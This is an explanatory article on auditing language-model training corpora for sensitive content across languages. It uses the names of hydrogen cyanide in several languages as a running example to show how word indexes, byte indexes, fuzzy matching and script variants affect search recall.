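# Searching language-model training corpora for sensitive content across languages

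## What a search of a training corpus covers, and in which languages

A training corpus is the text, mostly from the web, on which developers first train a language model. Auditors search these corpora for sensitive content, such as text on chemical weapons, hate speech, propaganda, private data and other material that a model might later reproduce or draw on. Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web and makes the copies available for free. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, or about 371 tebibytes of uncompressed data. That is too much for anyone to read, so in practice auditors rely on searches, which find only what they have the words to search for.

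In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) list what others have found in training data, including social security numbers, copyrighted journalism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation from the Kremlin-affiliated Pravda network. They argue for inspecting the data as well as the finished model because anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, undo its safety training with some further training, and regain access to whatever it absorbed from its corpus. They conclude that analysing and curating the training data is the only reliable approach to safety. That seems too strong, since they also report that Apertus, the open Swiss model whose data they indexed, does well on toxicity tests although toxic words abound in its corpus. Finding a word in the data therefore doesn't establish how the model behaves, but it does show what the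 model had the chance to learn, which is hard to determine from outside.

Even a small share of propaganda can amount to many pages in a large corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supplied between 0.2% and 0.5% of pages in the English-language part of FineWeb, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl, in crawls from 2013 to 2020. With around 200 million pages per crawl, that is roughly 400,000 to a million pages each time. The share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets, rather than editorially independent ones, rose from under 40% in 2013 to about two-thirds in 2020.

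To search at this scale, engineers build a full-text index, a data structure that finds every place where a given string or word occurs in a corpus. The auditor supplies a query list, the set of words and phrases to look up. Recall is the share of the relevant documents in the corpus that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. If a corpus holds 1,000 documents about a poison, and a search returns 500 documents, of which 400 are about the poison, recall is 40% and precision is 80%. An auditor can estimate precision by reading a sample of the results. Recall is much harder to estimate because the results don't include the relevant documents that the search missed.

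Sampling a corpus takes less computation than indexing it. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues mention an earlier study that examined 1% of Common Crawl, about 81 gigabytes. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate how common swearing is, but if only thirty documents in the whole corpus describe a particular weapon, the sample will probably contain none of them.

### How much of the crawl is in English

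English is by far the largest language in Common Crawl, but it accounts for less than half of the pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists these page shares from a crawl of early 2026: English 41.06%, German 5.98%, Japanese 5.72%, Chinese 4.99%, Spanish 4.66% and French 4.61%. Arabic, with about 370 million speakers, has only 0.65%, and Fijian and Dzongkha (the national language of Bhutan) have about 0.0001% each. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives 6.5% for Russian, and *Chitrakshara* (2026) gives about 0.2% for Hindi. These figures come from different crawls, and *Chitrakshara* puts English closer to 46%, so small differences between them mean little.

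Reporting a single share for each language also hides the pages that contain more than one. Common Crawl's language detector records up to three languages for a page, but the usual statistics count only the first. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses all the recorded languages. Among the pages eligible for that study in August 2026, 35.9% had English only, 37.3% had no English, 25.0% had English and at least one other language, and 1.7% had no language on record. About 61% of the pages therefore had some English text for an English query to match. On a mixed-language page, however, the English may be only a menu or a cookie notice, with the sensitive passage in another language.

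The mix of languages in the crawl also differs from that of the web. Common Crawl wrote in December 2024 that its data has always been biased towards English. It is hard to tell how large the bias is, because estimates for the whole web depend heavily on method. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that 20.08% of web pages are in English and 19.04% in Chinese. Among the million most visited sites, it estimates that Chinese drops to 2.77% and Hindi drops from 3.77% to 0.75%. Common Crawl's low share of Hindi may partly reflect a crawler that mostly reaches prominent sites, but this is a guess. For an audit, the language shares in the crawl matter more than those of the web, because developers train on the crawl.

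Even a small share of a web crawl like Common Crawl is a lot of text. FineWeb2, a corpus filtered from Common Crawl to complement the English FineWeb, holds 20 terabytes in 5 billion documents and covers over 1,000 languages. Common Crawl's language detector can distinguish only about 160, so FineWeb2 depends on a separate round of language identification, whose labels are sometimes wrong. The filtering also has to fit each language. *DCAD-2000* (2025) notes that setting FineWeb2's thresholds for more than 1,000 languages takes considerable computation and time.

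### Which public indexes hold text in other languages

Public indexes of training corpora mostly cover English-language corpora. The table gives sizes in tokens (words or pieces of words) where possible.

| Index | Text underneath | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 index | C4, 156 billion tokens | English only |
| ROOTS search tool | ROOTS, 1.6 terabytes | Multilingual, 46 natural languages |
| What's In My Big Data | C4; The Pile, 380 billion tokens; RedPajama, 1.4 trillion | Chiefly English |
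| infini-gram | The Pile; RedPajama; Dolma v1.7, 2.6 trillion tokens; OLMo 2 Instruct, 4.6 trillion | Chiefly English |
| infini-gram mini | Any corpus that a user loads | Those of the corpus |
| Apertus index | 8.6 trillion of 15.2 trillion training tokens | English, code, and a large multilingual part |
| Infini-News | 1.357 billion news articles | 1,172 language codes |

A corpus that is chiefly English can still contain text in other languages. The Pile includes proceedings of the European Parliament in many of its languages, and RedPajama includes Wikipedia in twenty languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic letters. A Russian query can therefore find matches in RedPajama. A Chinese or Hindi query can match only stray text that got past the English filters, so an auditor who gets a handful of hits learns almost nothing about Chinese or Hindi text on the web.

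ROOTS, the older exception, is the training corpus of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022. Its search tool was the first to offer both exact search and fuzzy search, which tolerates small differences in spelling, over a corpus of this kind. But ROOTS is small by present standards, at 1.6 terabytes, and it is the training data of only one ageing model.

Infini-gram mini is a more compact version of the search engine infini-gram. Both work on raw bytes, so neither favors English, and the languages an index covers depend on the corpus loaded into it. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) uses infini-gram mini to index Common Crawl's whole news archive from August 2016 to April 2026. The median query across all 1.357 billion articles takes about 6.5 milliseconds; without an index, the same queries took 800 milliseconds or more on a single month. English accounts for 506.8 million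 articles, or 37%. The archive has 1,172 language codes, but only 280 of them appear on at least 1,000 articles. At an estimated 1.19 trillion tokens, the archive is comparable in size to a training corpus, but it contains only news, so a search that finds no sensitive content there is little evidence about forums or chemistry textbooks.

The Apertus index comes closest to offering a multilingual search of a recent model's training data. Its largest part is 4,815 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages in English. Non-English text from FineWeb2 and from FineWeb2-HQ, a selection of FineWeb2's better documents in twenty high-resource languages, adds 3,557 billion tokens, or about 41% of the index. Most of the rest is computer code.

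For languages outside those twenty, the index contains a random third of FineWeb2, so a rare FineWeb2 document in Thai or Kabyle has about a one in three chance of being included. This matters less when the index is used to study what Apertus saw in its first phase of training than when it is used as a proxy for the multilingual web.

FineWeb2-HQ deliberately repeats good documents, up to eight times. When Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed its high-quality European part, they found that about 68% of the documents were duplicates and kept one copy of each. They also say that they report raw counts because what a model memorises depends on how often it is trained on a piece of text. For these languages, removing duplicates conflicts with that reason, since a French page that the model may have been trained on eight times counts as one hit.

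An index can contain text in languages that nobody uses to search it. Mendu and colleagues, who studied harmful web text in 2025, name their restriction to English as a limitation. An auditor using the Apertus index faces a related limitation, because the index includes Thai documents but she still has to know which Thai terms to search for.

### One chemical in six languages

Hydrogen cyanide, a poisonous gas that has been used as a weapon and also has ordinary industrial uses, is one of 17 entries on the list of chemical terms that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues ran against the Apertus index. They point out that most mentions of such a common compound have nothing to do with making weapons, so the name alone is a low-precision query. It is still a good query for studying recall, because every language with a chemistry textbook has a name for the compound.

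| Language | Usual names | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of web pages (OBDILCI) | Articles in Infini-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | hydrogen cyanide | 41.06% | 20.08% | 506.8 million |
| German | Cyanwasserstoff, Blausäure | 5.98% | 2.15% | 84.5 million |
| Russian | циановодород, синильная кислота | 6.5% | 3.75% | 88.3 million |
| Chinese | 氰化氢 (simplified), 氰化氫 (traditional) | 4.99% | 19.04% | 15.6 million |
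| Hindi | हाइड्रोजन सायनाइड | 0.2% | 3.77% | 20.1 million |
| Arabic | سيانيد الهيدروجين | 0.65% | 3.65% | 32.1 million |

None of the other names for hydrogen cyanide contains the English string. The German chemical name is a single compound word, and the everyday name, Blausäure ("blue acid"), has nothing in common with the English one. Russian has a similar pair of names. The Chinese name is three characters with no space before or after. The Hindi name spells out the sound of the English one in Devanagari, a script also used for Nepali and Marathi, while the Arabic name puts the word for cyanide first. The formula HCN is the same in every language, but a search for those three letters also matches a lot of text unrelated to the poison.

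The table also shows that the mix of languages varies by corpus. Common Crawl has about 25 times as many Chinese pages as Hindi ones, yet Infini-News has more articles in Hindi than in Chinese. An auditor deciding which translation to pay for first would therefore choose differently for each corpus.

### An accounting of recall

A relevant document can drop out of a search at several points, and it helps to keep them apart. Let R be the overall recall of an audit. Then, adding up over every language L in the corpus:

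R = Σ_L ( s_L × i_L × q_L × m_L )

- s_L is the share of all relevant documents in the corpus that are in language L, so that these shares add up to one.
- i_L is the chance that a relevant document in language L is in the index at all.
- q_L is the chance that the auditor runs the right list over that document, which fails if no list exists for the language or if a wrong label has put the document in another language's partition (the part of a corpus stored under one language label).
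- m_L is the chance that at least one entry on the list matches the text in the form in which the index holds it.

Each probability applies only to documents that passed the previous step, so multiplying the probabilities does not require the steps to be independent. A page in two languages is classified by the language of its relevant passage.

Because the factors multiply, a zero in any of them removes the language from the result. An auditor with a perfect Hindi list would find almost nothing in C4, which has almost no Hindi text. Without a Hindi list, the auditor would find nothing even in a complete index of Hindi text. An audit with only English queries also cannot have a recall above English's share of the relevant documents, except where text in other languages happens to contain an English search term. Better English queries raise m for English but do not raise this limit.

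The ceiling depends on s_L, which cannot be read from the crawl's language statistics. Those statistics cover pages of every kind, and there is no reason to expect sensitive material to be spread across languages in the same proportions as other text. Filtering can shift the proportions further. Before training Apertus, its developers ran toxicity filters in nine languages but not in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few language tools. If the filters worked, the toxic text still in that corpus is disproportionately in unfiltered languages, some of which also have no query list.

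## How a text index matches words, and where other languages drop out

A search can miss a page that contains the exact word an auditor wants, because the index compares processed forms of the page and the query, and these can differ even where a reader would see the same word. The factor m_L in the recall accounting above represents this effect. Two index designs are common for training corpora. A word index, such as Elasticsearch, splits text into words and records where each one occurs. A string index, such as infini-gram, finds an exact sequence of symbols.

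### How a word index processes text

Elasticsearch, a search engine that runs on the open-source library Lucene, passes each document through an analyzer, a series of steps that split and normalise the text, before storing it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes the analyzer for an index that preceded the Apertus index and covers the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb2. The analyzer removes HTML tags, splits the text into words, converts them to lower case and replaces accented letters with plain ones, so that "é" becomes "e" (ASCII folding). It then drops English stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Finally, an English stemmer cuts off endings, so that "climate" and "climates" both become "climat".

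These steps turn "Bitter almonds contain traces of hydrogen cyanide" into six terms: bitter, almond, contain, trace, hydrogen and cyanid. For each term, the index keeps a list of the documents that contain it and the positions where it occurs. The query "hydrogen cyanide" goes through the same steps, so the engine looks up "hydrogen" and "cyanid".

The type of query determines which documents count as hits. A match query accepts any document that contains either term, so a two-word query containing "hydrogen" also returns pages about hydrogen cars, although pages with both terms rank higher. A phrase query requires both terms in order and next to each other, unless the auditor allows a gap. An exact term query looks up a single unprocessed word in a separate copy of the text, stored without folding or stemming, so it returns nothing for a two-word name.

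Stemming raises recall, but it can lower precision even in English. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for "transtrenders", a derogatory word for people accused of only pretending to be transgender. The stemmer removes the "-ers", and the top five results included a page from an investment firm called Transtrend.

### When an English query finds text in other languages

A German page about "Blausäure" produces the term "blausaur" in this index, so the English query misses the page unless it also contains some English. It often does, since a chemistry article in German or Russian may cite English papers whose titles include "hydrogen cyanide". The formula HCN and the registry numbers that chemists use for compounds also work across languages.

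Some names are similar enough for the analyzer to merge them by accident. It shortens "cyanide" to "cyanid", which is the German word, so a search for "cyanide" alone also finds German pages. "Phosgene", another entry on the Apertus list of chemicals, becomes "phosgen", as do the German "Phosgen" and, once ASCII folding removes the accent, the French "phosgène". The Italian "fosgene" and the Spanish "fosgeno" don't match it. ASCII folding has no effect on Cyrillic, Arabic, Devanagari or Chinese characters, so these accidental matches occur only between languages written in Latin script.

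Such hits can mislead an auditor. Pages that cite English papers or use formulas are more likely to be scholarly than the average page about the compound. The few German results from an English query may therefore look reassuringly academic, while the query misses a forum thread that calls the compound only "Blausäure".

### Losses that remain with a query in the right language

Translating the query solves the largest problem, but others remain. German writers without an umlaut key often type "ae" for "ä". The analyzer folds "Blausäure" to "blausaure" before stemming, while "Blausaeure" keeps its extra "e", so a search for one spelling misses the other. Folding can also merge unrelated words. "Schwul" (gay) and "schwül" (humid) become the same term, so a search for homophobic language in German also returns text about humid weather.

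An English stemmer handles few German inflections. It leaves the "-en" on the plural "Blausäuren", so the plural doesn't match the singular. It does remove the "-s" from the genitive "Cyanwasserstoffs", but only because English also has an "-s" ending. English stop words cause a smaller problem. Lucene's default list includes "or", which means "gold" in French, and "not", which as a German noun means "distress", so this index drops both words, even from French and German text.

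Compounds cause a bigger loss of matches. German joins nouns into single words, so a word index treats "Blausäurevergiftung" (hydrogen cyanide poisoning) as one token, unrelated to "Blausäure" (hydrogen cyanide). Lucene has dictionary-based filters that split compounds, as well as stemmers for German, French, Italian and Russian. Altemir Marinas and colleagues mention none of them.

In Russian, the everyday name for hydrogen cyanide changes with its role in the sentence:

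| Case | Form |
|---|---|
| Nominative | синильная кислота |
| Genitive | синильной кислоты |
| Dative and prepositional | синильной кислоте |
| Accusative | синильную кислоту |
| Instrumental | синильной кислотой |

Without a Russian stemmer, a phrase query using the dictionary form matches only the nominative. A Russian page that mentions the poison several times will often include the nominative, but a page that mentions it only once in passing may not.

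Chinese and Thai have no spaces between words, and Lucene's standard tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, treats the two differently. It makes each Chinese character a separate token. A phrase query for 氰化氢 (hydrogen cyanide) matches those three characters in sequence, so it finds the name wherever it occurs. A match query for the same name is nearly useless because it matches any page containing 化, a very common character used in many words for change.

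In Thai, the same tokenizer keeps an unbroken run of letters as one token, because finding the words inside it takes a dictionary. Thai writers put spaces between phrases and sentences, so a token may be half a sentence long. A search for the Thai name for hydrogen cyanide, ไฮโดรเจนไซยาไนด์, finds it only where it stands alone between spaces or punctuation marks. Elasticsearch also offers a Thai tokenizer, but Altemir Mariñas and colleagues list only standard tokenization for the Apertus index. If they used standard tokenization for Thai too, their count of 0.3 million hits for Thai obscenities is probably far too low.

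It is unclear whether the Apertus index uses stemming. The Apertus paper leaves stemming and stop words out of its list of steps, but its explanation of phrase queries uses the stems "climat" and "chang". An auditor who wants to know which forms of a word the index can find would have to test it or read the code.

### How a string index finds a sequence

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that uses no stemming or folding. A language model's tokenizer converts the corpus into tokens, and the index stores each token as a two-byte number. The builder then sorts every position in the corpus by its suffix, the text from that position to the end. The sorted list of positions is called a suffix array, and its i-th entry gives the starting point of the i-th suffix in sorted order.

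The positions where "hydrogen cyanide" begins are all next to each other in this array, just as words that begin with "cyan" are next to each other in a dictionary. The engine finds the first and last of these positions by repeatedly halving the range, and the distance between them gives the count. For a query of length L in a corpus of length N, search time grows with L + log N, so a corpus ten times as large takes only a little longer to search. On RedPajama, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

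Matching tokens reintroduces some of the problems with word boundaries. A tokenizer can split the same letters differently depending on their surroundings. If one piece covers the end of "Blausäure" and the start of "vergiftung", a search for "Blausäure" misses "Blausäurevergiftung" because the query's token sequence doesn't occur in it. In languages with spaces, most tokenizers don't form pieces that run from one word into the next. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a piece may join the last character of a name to whatever follows. How often this happens depends on the tokenizer. Llama 2's, which Liu and colleagues used for one version of their index, has 32,000 pieces, and few of them combine several Chinese characters. Newer multilingual tokenizers have many more pieces of this kind.

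*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by indexing the raw bytes of the text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding of text on the web, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Chinese or Devanagari character three. The name for hydrogen cyanide is 16 bytes long in English and 49 in Hindi, so the Hindi search takes more steps but loses no information.

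Their index is an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array. It stores the Burrows-Wheeler transform, a string that lists, for each suffix in sorted order, the byte just before it. To count a query, the engine works from its last byte to its first. At each step it holds the range from l to r of suffixes that begin with the part of the query processed so far. For the next byte c to the left, the new range is:

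l′ = C[c] + rank(c, l)

r′ = C[c] + rank(c, r)

Here C[c] is the number of bytes in the corpus that sort before c, and rank(c, i) is the number of times c occurs among the first i bytes of the transform. After the search has processed every byte of the query, r − l is the number of times the query occurs in the corpus. To save space, the index stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others when a search needs them. The index is 44% the size of the corpus, whereas Elasticsearch indexes and full suffix arrays are usually larger than the text.

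A byte search for "Blausäure" finds the word inside "Blausäurevergiftung", and a search for "синильн" finds all five Russian forms. Byte search also works in Thai and Chinese because it doesn't need to know where words begin. Xu and colleagues indexed the Pile, DCLM-baseline (a large English corpus), and 28 terabytes of Common Crawl text from January to March 2025. The crawls are multilingual, so an auditor can run such searches on them today.

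The index matches text exactly, so any difference in spelling, capitalization or spacing prevents a match. "Blausaeure" and "BLAUSÄURE" each need their own query, and a search for "hydrogen cyanide" misses the phrase if a line break separates the two words. Searching for "lausäure", without the first letter, finds both "Blausäure" and words like "Gesamtblausäure" (total hydrogen cyanide, a measure in food testing), where the "b" is lowercase. An auditor has to know the language well to think of such queries.

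Liu and colleagues' infini-gram supports queries that require several groups of alternatives, which amounts to AND and OR, so an auditor could enter the five Russian forms as alternatives in one query. Altemir Marinas and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they say that infini-gram lacks AND, OR and NOT, and count this in Elasticsearch's favour.

### Fuzzy matching by edit distance

Fuzzy matching accepts words spelled similarly to the query. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. Elasticsearch typically allows one or two such edits per word.

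Allowing two edits recovers several of the matches lost above. "Blausaeure" is one edit from "Blausäure" after folding, and each word in the five Russian forms is at most two edits from its dictionary form. The compound "Blausäurevergiftung" is still missed because it is ten letters longer than the query. The following table applies these rules to the running example and shows expected results, not test results.

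| Text on the page | Query | Phrase query, English analyzer | Fuzzy query, two edits per word | Byte string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAUSÄURE | Blausäure | found | found | missed |
| Blausaeure | Blausäure | missed | found | missed |
| Blausäurevergiftung | Blausäure | missed | missed | found |
| синильной кислоты | синильная кислота | missed | found | missed |
| ไฮโดรเจนไซยาไนด์ inside a longer run of letters | ไฮโดรเจนไซยาไนด์ | missed | missed | found |

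Edit distance can match words across languages only when they look alike. "Cyanide" is one edit from the German "Cyanid", two from the French "cyanure" and four from the Spanish "cianuro". The Russian "цианид" sounds similar but shares no characters with "cyanide", so the distance is seven, the full length of the English word. "Cyanine", a family of dyes, is only one edit from "cyanide". An auditor who allows the four edits needed to match the Spanish word will also match many unrelated words.

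The FineWeb2 index gives some idea of what fuzzy matching does at scale. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched it for terms from Weaponized Words, a multilingual lexicon of slurs and other abusive language, and report the average number of hits per query:

| Query type | Swiss German | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact term | 14.7 | 5,290 | 4,480 | 5,276 |
| Phrase | 21.3 | 7,590 | 7,607 | 5,887 |
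| Match | 210.0 | 7,755 | 9,163 | 7,360 |
| Fuzzy | 520.4 | 8,637 | 9,382 | 8,755 |

The averages in the three columns on the right look suspicious because none exceeds 10,000. By default, Elasticsearch counts hits exactly only up to 10,000 and then reports a lower bound, according to Elastic's *The _search API*. Elastic's *Track total hits* describes the same default for the older version 7.2. The German data, at 634 gigabytes, is about 5,600 times the size of the Swiss German data, but its average for exact terms is only 360 times as high.

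The Swiss German column provides stronger evidence of a cap. With 53 queries, the averages imply 11,131 hits for the match queries and 1,131 for the phrase queries, a difference of exactly 10,000. The two types give the same result for single words, so the difference must come from multi-word entries. One such entry in the German lexicon is "halt die Fresse" (a rude way of saying "shut up"). As a match query, it returns any page with the common word "die", which an English stop list doesn't remove. The equal number of queries suggests that the Swiss German queries used the same lexicon. If so, this one entry probably reached the cap as a match query and found nothing as a phrase query.

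The later counts for Apertus fit this explanation. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found 9.9 million German hits there for 31 terms from the same lexicon, or about 320,000 per term. The table's averages for German, French and Italian are therefore almost certainly too low. They also make the query types look more alike than they are, because a common term reaches 10,000 with any query type.

That leaves Swiss German as the only useful comparison, but its fuzzy-matching figure is also hard to interpret. The 52 queries averaged 520 hits each, or about 27,000 in total. Two short terms that resemble common words could account for 20,000 of those if both reached the cap. Nobody measured how many of the extra hits were relevant, so the rise from 14.7 to 520 hits per query doesn't mean that fuzzy matching found 35 times as much abuse.

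Switching from exact terms to phrase queries raises the total from 778 to 1,131 hits, an increase of 45%. Most of the lexicon's entries are single words, for which the two query types differ mainly in folding and stemming. Even an English analyzer therefore considerably changes the results for Swiss German, though some of the additional hits may be false ones like "schwül". Swiss German also has no standard spelling, so a lexicon of standard German words would miss many local forms.

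Fuzzy queries are also slow, averaging 3.5 seconds on the German index compared with 0.09 seconds for phrase queries. That is tolerable for a list of fifty terms, but the time adds up for thousands of terms in dozens of languages.

Searching for text already known to be in the index gives much better results. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for the exact text of random passages from the Swiss German data. They found 98.7% of single words, all passages of 10 and 100 words, and 99.5% of passages of 300 words. English stop words may explain some of the missing single words, since a query for "in" is empty once stop words are removed. The index therefore rarely fails when the auditor has the exact wording, but in an actual audit she has to guess it.

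### Soft matching by word vectors

Soft matching compares meanings instead of spellings. It uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which words occur. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. Soft matching measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

*SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) applies this to corpus search in two steps. For each word of the query, the program finds every vocabulary word whose cosine with it is at or above a threshold. It then looks up the positions of those words in an ordinary word index and keeps the places where they occur in the right order. A query for "Theorem 1" therefore also finds "Lemma 5". Comparing vectors is the slow part, and the program does this only for the vocabulary, not the whole text, so it can search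 3.4 billion English words in less than a tenth of a second.

For inflected languages, matching words by their vectors is more flexible than counting edits. Deguchi and colleagues give the example of "person" and "people", which fuzzy matching will probably miss, and they demonstrate the method on Latin, which has many word endings. It should also help with the Russian case forms, because the forms of "кислота" occur in similar contexts. It wouldn't find "Blausäure" inside a compound unless the compound's own vector were similar.

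Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, replace the word index with a suffix array and extend the method to 1.4 trillion tokens, where 95% of searches finish within 0.28 seconds. Their program also allows for inserted or missing words. When query and text have the same number of words, it scores the match as follows, where c_i is the cosine for the i-th pair of words and β is 10,000:

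similarity = 1 − log_β ( 1 + Σ_i ( β^(1 − c_i) − 1 ) )

The score stays close to the lowest cosine of any word pair, so one badly matched word gives the whole phrase a low score. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word pairs have cosines of 0.63 and 0.85, and the phrase score is 0.62.

Yoneda and colleagues tested the program by searching a training corpus for questions from standard AI benchmarks. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Soft search added 36, and inspection confirmed 29 of them, a gain of about 9% over exact search's total. Most of the 29 involved small changes, such as an added comma or a different number, so the gain is little evidence of how much paraphrased text remains undetected.

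Words used in similar ways can also differ in meaning. In a search for "olympics gold medalist", the program ranked "olympics silver medalist" above "olympic gold medallist", which differs from the query only in spelling and form. An auditor searching for one poison may similarly get other poisons before a variant of its name. That could help in a general survey of dangerous chemicals, but it makes counts for a single compound unreliable.

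Neither program can currently match a query in one language to text in another. Yoneda and colleagues searched corpora in seven languages, but they used separate vectors and queries for each. When a program learns the vectors for two languages separately, the directions in one set have no relation to those in the other, so the cosine between an English word and a Russian one is meaningless. Researchers have made word vectors that place several languages in a common space, and nothing in the matching method prevents it from using them.

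Even with such vectors, the program would still compare words one at a time. Yoneda and colleagues note that it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and the names for hydrogen cyanide pose the same problem. Among the five other languages, only Hindi uses two words that correspond to "hydrogen" and "cyanide" in that order. The Russian "синильная кислота", for example, corresponds word for word to the older English name "prussic acid".

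## Scripts, spelling variants and romanised text

Computers store text as numbers, and in many languages the same word can be stored as more than one sequence of numbers. Even a query with the right ending may therefore miss some occurrences of the word.

### What Unicode normalisation repairs

The Unicode standard gives every character a number, called its code. The "ä" in "Blausäure" has its own code, but a program can also store it as a plain "a" followed by a separate code for the two dots. The two versions look the same on screen, but in UTF-8 the word is 10 bytes long with the first and 11 with the second, so a byte search for one misses the other. A word index can miss it too, because Lucene's ASCII folding does not remove an accent stored as a separate code.

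Normalisation converts such variants to one form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) sets out the steps. To produce the form NFD, a program splits every character into its parts and puts the marks on each letter into a fixed order. To produce NFC, the usual form on the web, it then rejoins the parts wherever a single code exists for the combination. Two looser forms, NFKD and NFKC, also replace characters that differ only in style or layout, such as superscripts, with their plain equivalents.

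| Difference | Example | NFC merges them | NFKC merges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code or letter plus accent | ä | yes | yes |
| Order of several marks on a letter | Arabic doubling mark before or after a vowel mark | yes | yes |
| Full-width Latin letters in Chinese or Japanese text | ＨＣＮ, HCN | no | yes |
| Arabic letters stored by their position in the word | ﻋ, ع | no | yes |
| Optional vowel marks | سُمّ, سم (poison) | no | no |
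| Arabic and Persian codes for similar letters | ي, ی | no | no |
| Simplified and traditional Chinese | 氢, 氫 (hydrogen) | no | no |
| Two scripts for one language | цијановодоник, cijanovodonik | no | no |

The first two rows cause few problems for an audit. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, text that isn't in NFC is rare, and some of it comes from an old Apple file system that split accented letters in file names. Applying NFC to both the index and the query doesn't reduce precision, since it merges only codes that stand for the same character.

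NFKC loses information. For example, it turns 10⁵ into 105, and the Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text. In a search index, the damage is small as long as the engine keeps the original text for display and uses the NFKC copy only for matching.

The cases in the lower half of the table need separate rules for each language. Writers of Arabic and Hebrew usually omit short vowels, marking them mainly in scripture, poetry and schoolbooks, or where a word would otherwise be ambiguous. An index can delete these marks with little loss of precision because most pages lack them. The rule has to be limited to those scripts, because Hindi vowel signs are also marks in Unicode, and a filter that deleted every mark would reduce हाइड्रोजन (hydrogen) to little more than its consonants.

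The letters *kaf* and *ya* look similar in Arabic and Persian, but each has a separate character code for each language. The Persian name for hydrogen cyanide, هیدروژن سیانید, contains *ya* three times. Older Persian keyboard software often produced the Arabic code, so the name as typed then can differ from the modern string in three places. Lucene has filters that merge the Arabic and Persian codes, but its standard analyzer doesn't include them. Its Arabic filter also merges *ya* with a dotless letter used at the ends of words, so علي (the name Ali) becomes the same as على ("on"). This hardly affects a search for a chemical, but a search for someone called Ali would match a large part of all Arabic pages.

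### Languages with more than one script

Serbian has two scripts in everyday use. Each Cyrillic letter corresponds to one Latin letter or pair of letters, so a program can convert цијановодоник to cijanovodonik without error. Conversion in the other direction has a few exceptions. For example, "nj" usually stands for one sound, but in "injekcija" (injection) it stands for two. An auditor can therefore write a query in one script and use a program to produce it in the other.

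It can be hard to find the right partition of a corpus to search. The FineWeb2 corpus (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) has a separate partition for each of 1,868 pairs of language and script. The 80 largest include Serbian in Cyrillic script, with 4.1 million documents, but not Serbian in Latin script. They also include Bosnian in Latin script, with 21.2 million documents, although Serbia has about twice as many people as Bosnia. Serbian, Bosnian and Croatian are very similar, so much of the Serbian text in Latin script is probably in the Bosnian and Croatian partitions.

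Uzbek is listed in both scripts, with 1.36 million documents in the Cyrillic partition and 1.23 million in the Latin one. The Cyrillic partition takes up more disk space (6.12 gigabytes to 4.45) because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, but the Latin partition has about a quarter more words. An auditor with a good Uzbek term list in only one script would miss roughly half of the documents.

The Chinese partition contains both simplified and traditional characters, so the auditor needs to search it for both 氰化氢 and 氰化氫. Converting everything to simplified characters before indexing is easier, and it works well because conversion in that direction is almost always unambiguous. It does merge some words, such as those written with the traditional characters 發 ("emit") and 髮 ("hair"), which both become 发. This rarely matters in a search for a three-character name, but it matters in a search for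 a single character.

### Romanised text and its many spellings

Many people write their language in Latin letters even though it has another script. Hindi speakers type "aap kaise hain" for आप कैसे हैं ("how are you?"). *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of how language models handle such text, cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised. Greek speakers call their version Greeklish, and Arabic speakers call theirs Arabizi. Russian speakers mostly use Latin letters when they have no Cyrillic keyboard. Chari, Ounis and MacAvaney (2025), in *Lost in Transliteration*, give ease of typing as the main reason for romanising, along with avoiding switching keyboards and hiding spelling mistakes.

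Schools don't teach informal romanised spellings, so writers make up their own on different principles. The Greek υδροκυάνιο (hydrogen cyanide) can become "idrokianio" by sound, "ydrokyanio" by the usual transliteration, or "udrokuanio" because υ looks like a "u". In Arabizi, digits stand for sounds that Latin letters lack, such as 3 for ع.

The Dakshina dataset of 2020, an early measure of spelling variation in romanised Indian languages, pairs 265,000 words in eleven South Asian languages with Latin spellings that people wrote for them. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset has an average of 2.8 spellings per word, ranging from 1.7 to 4.2 by language. It gives the example of the Hindi word संपूर्ण ("complete"), which people spell sampoorn, samporan, sampuran and sumpoorn. The averages are probably higher on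 the web, where far more people write than contributed to the dataset.

Now take the Russian "синильная", the first word of the everyday name for hydrogen cyanide. A writer can mark the soft sign ь with an apostrophe or drop it, and can write the ending as -aya, -aja or -aia. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 spellings:

- sinilnaya, sinilnaja, sinilnaia
- sinil'naya, sinil'naja, sinil'naia

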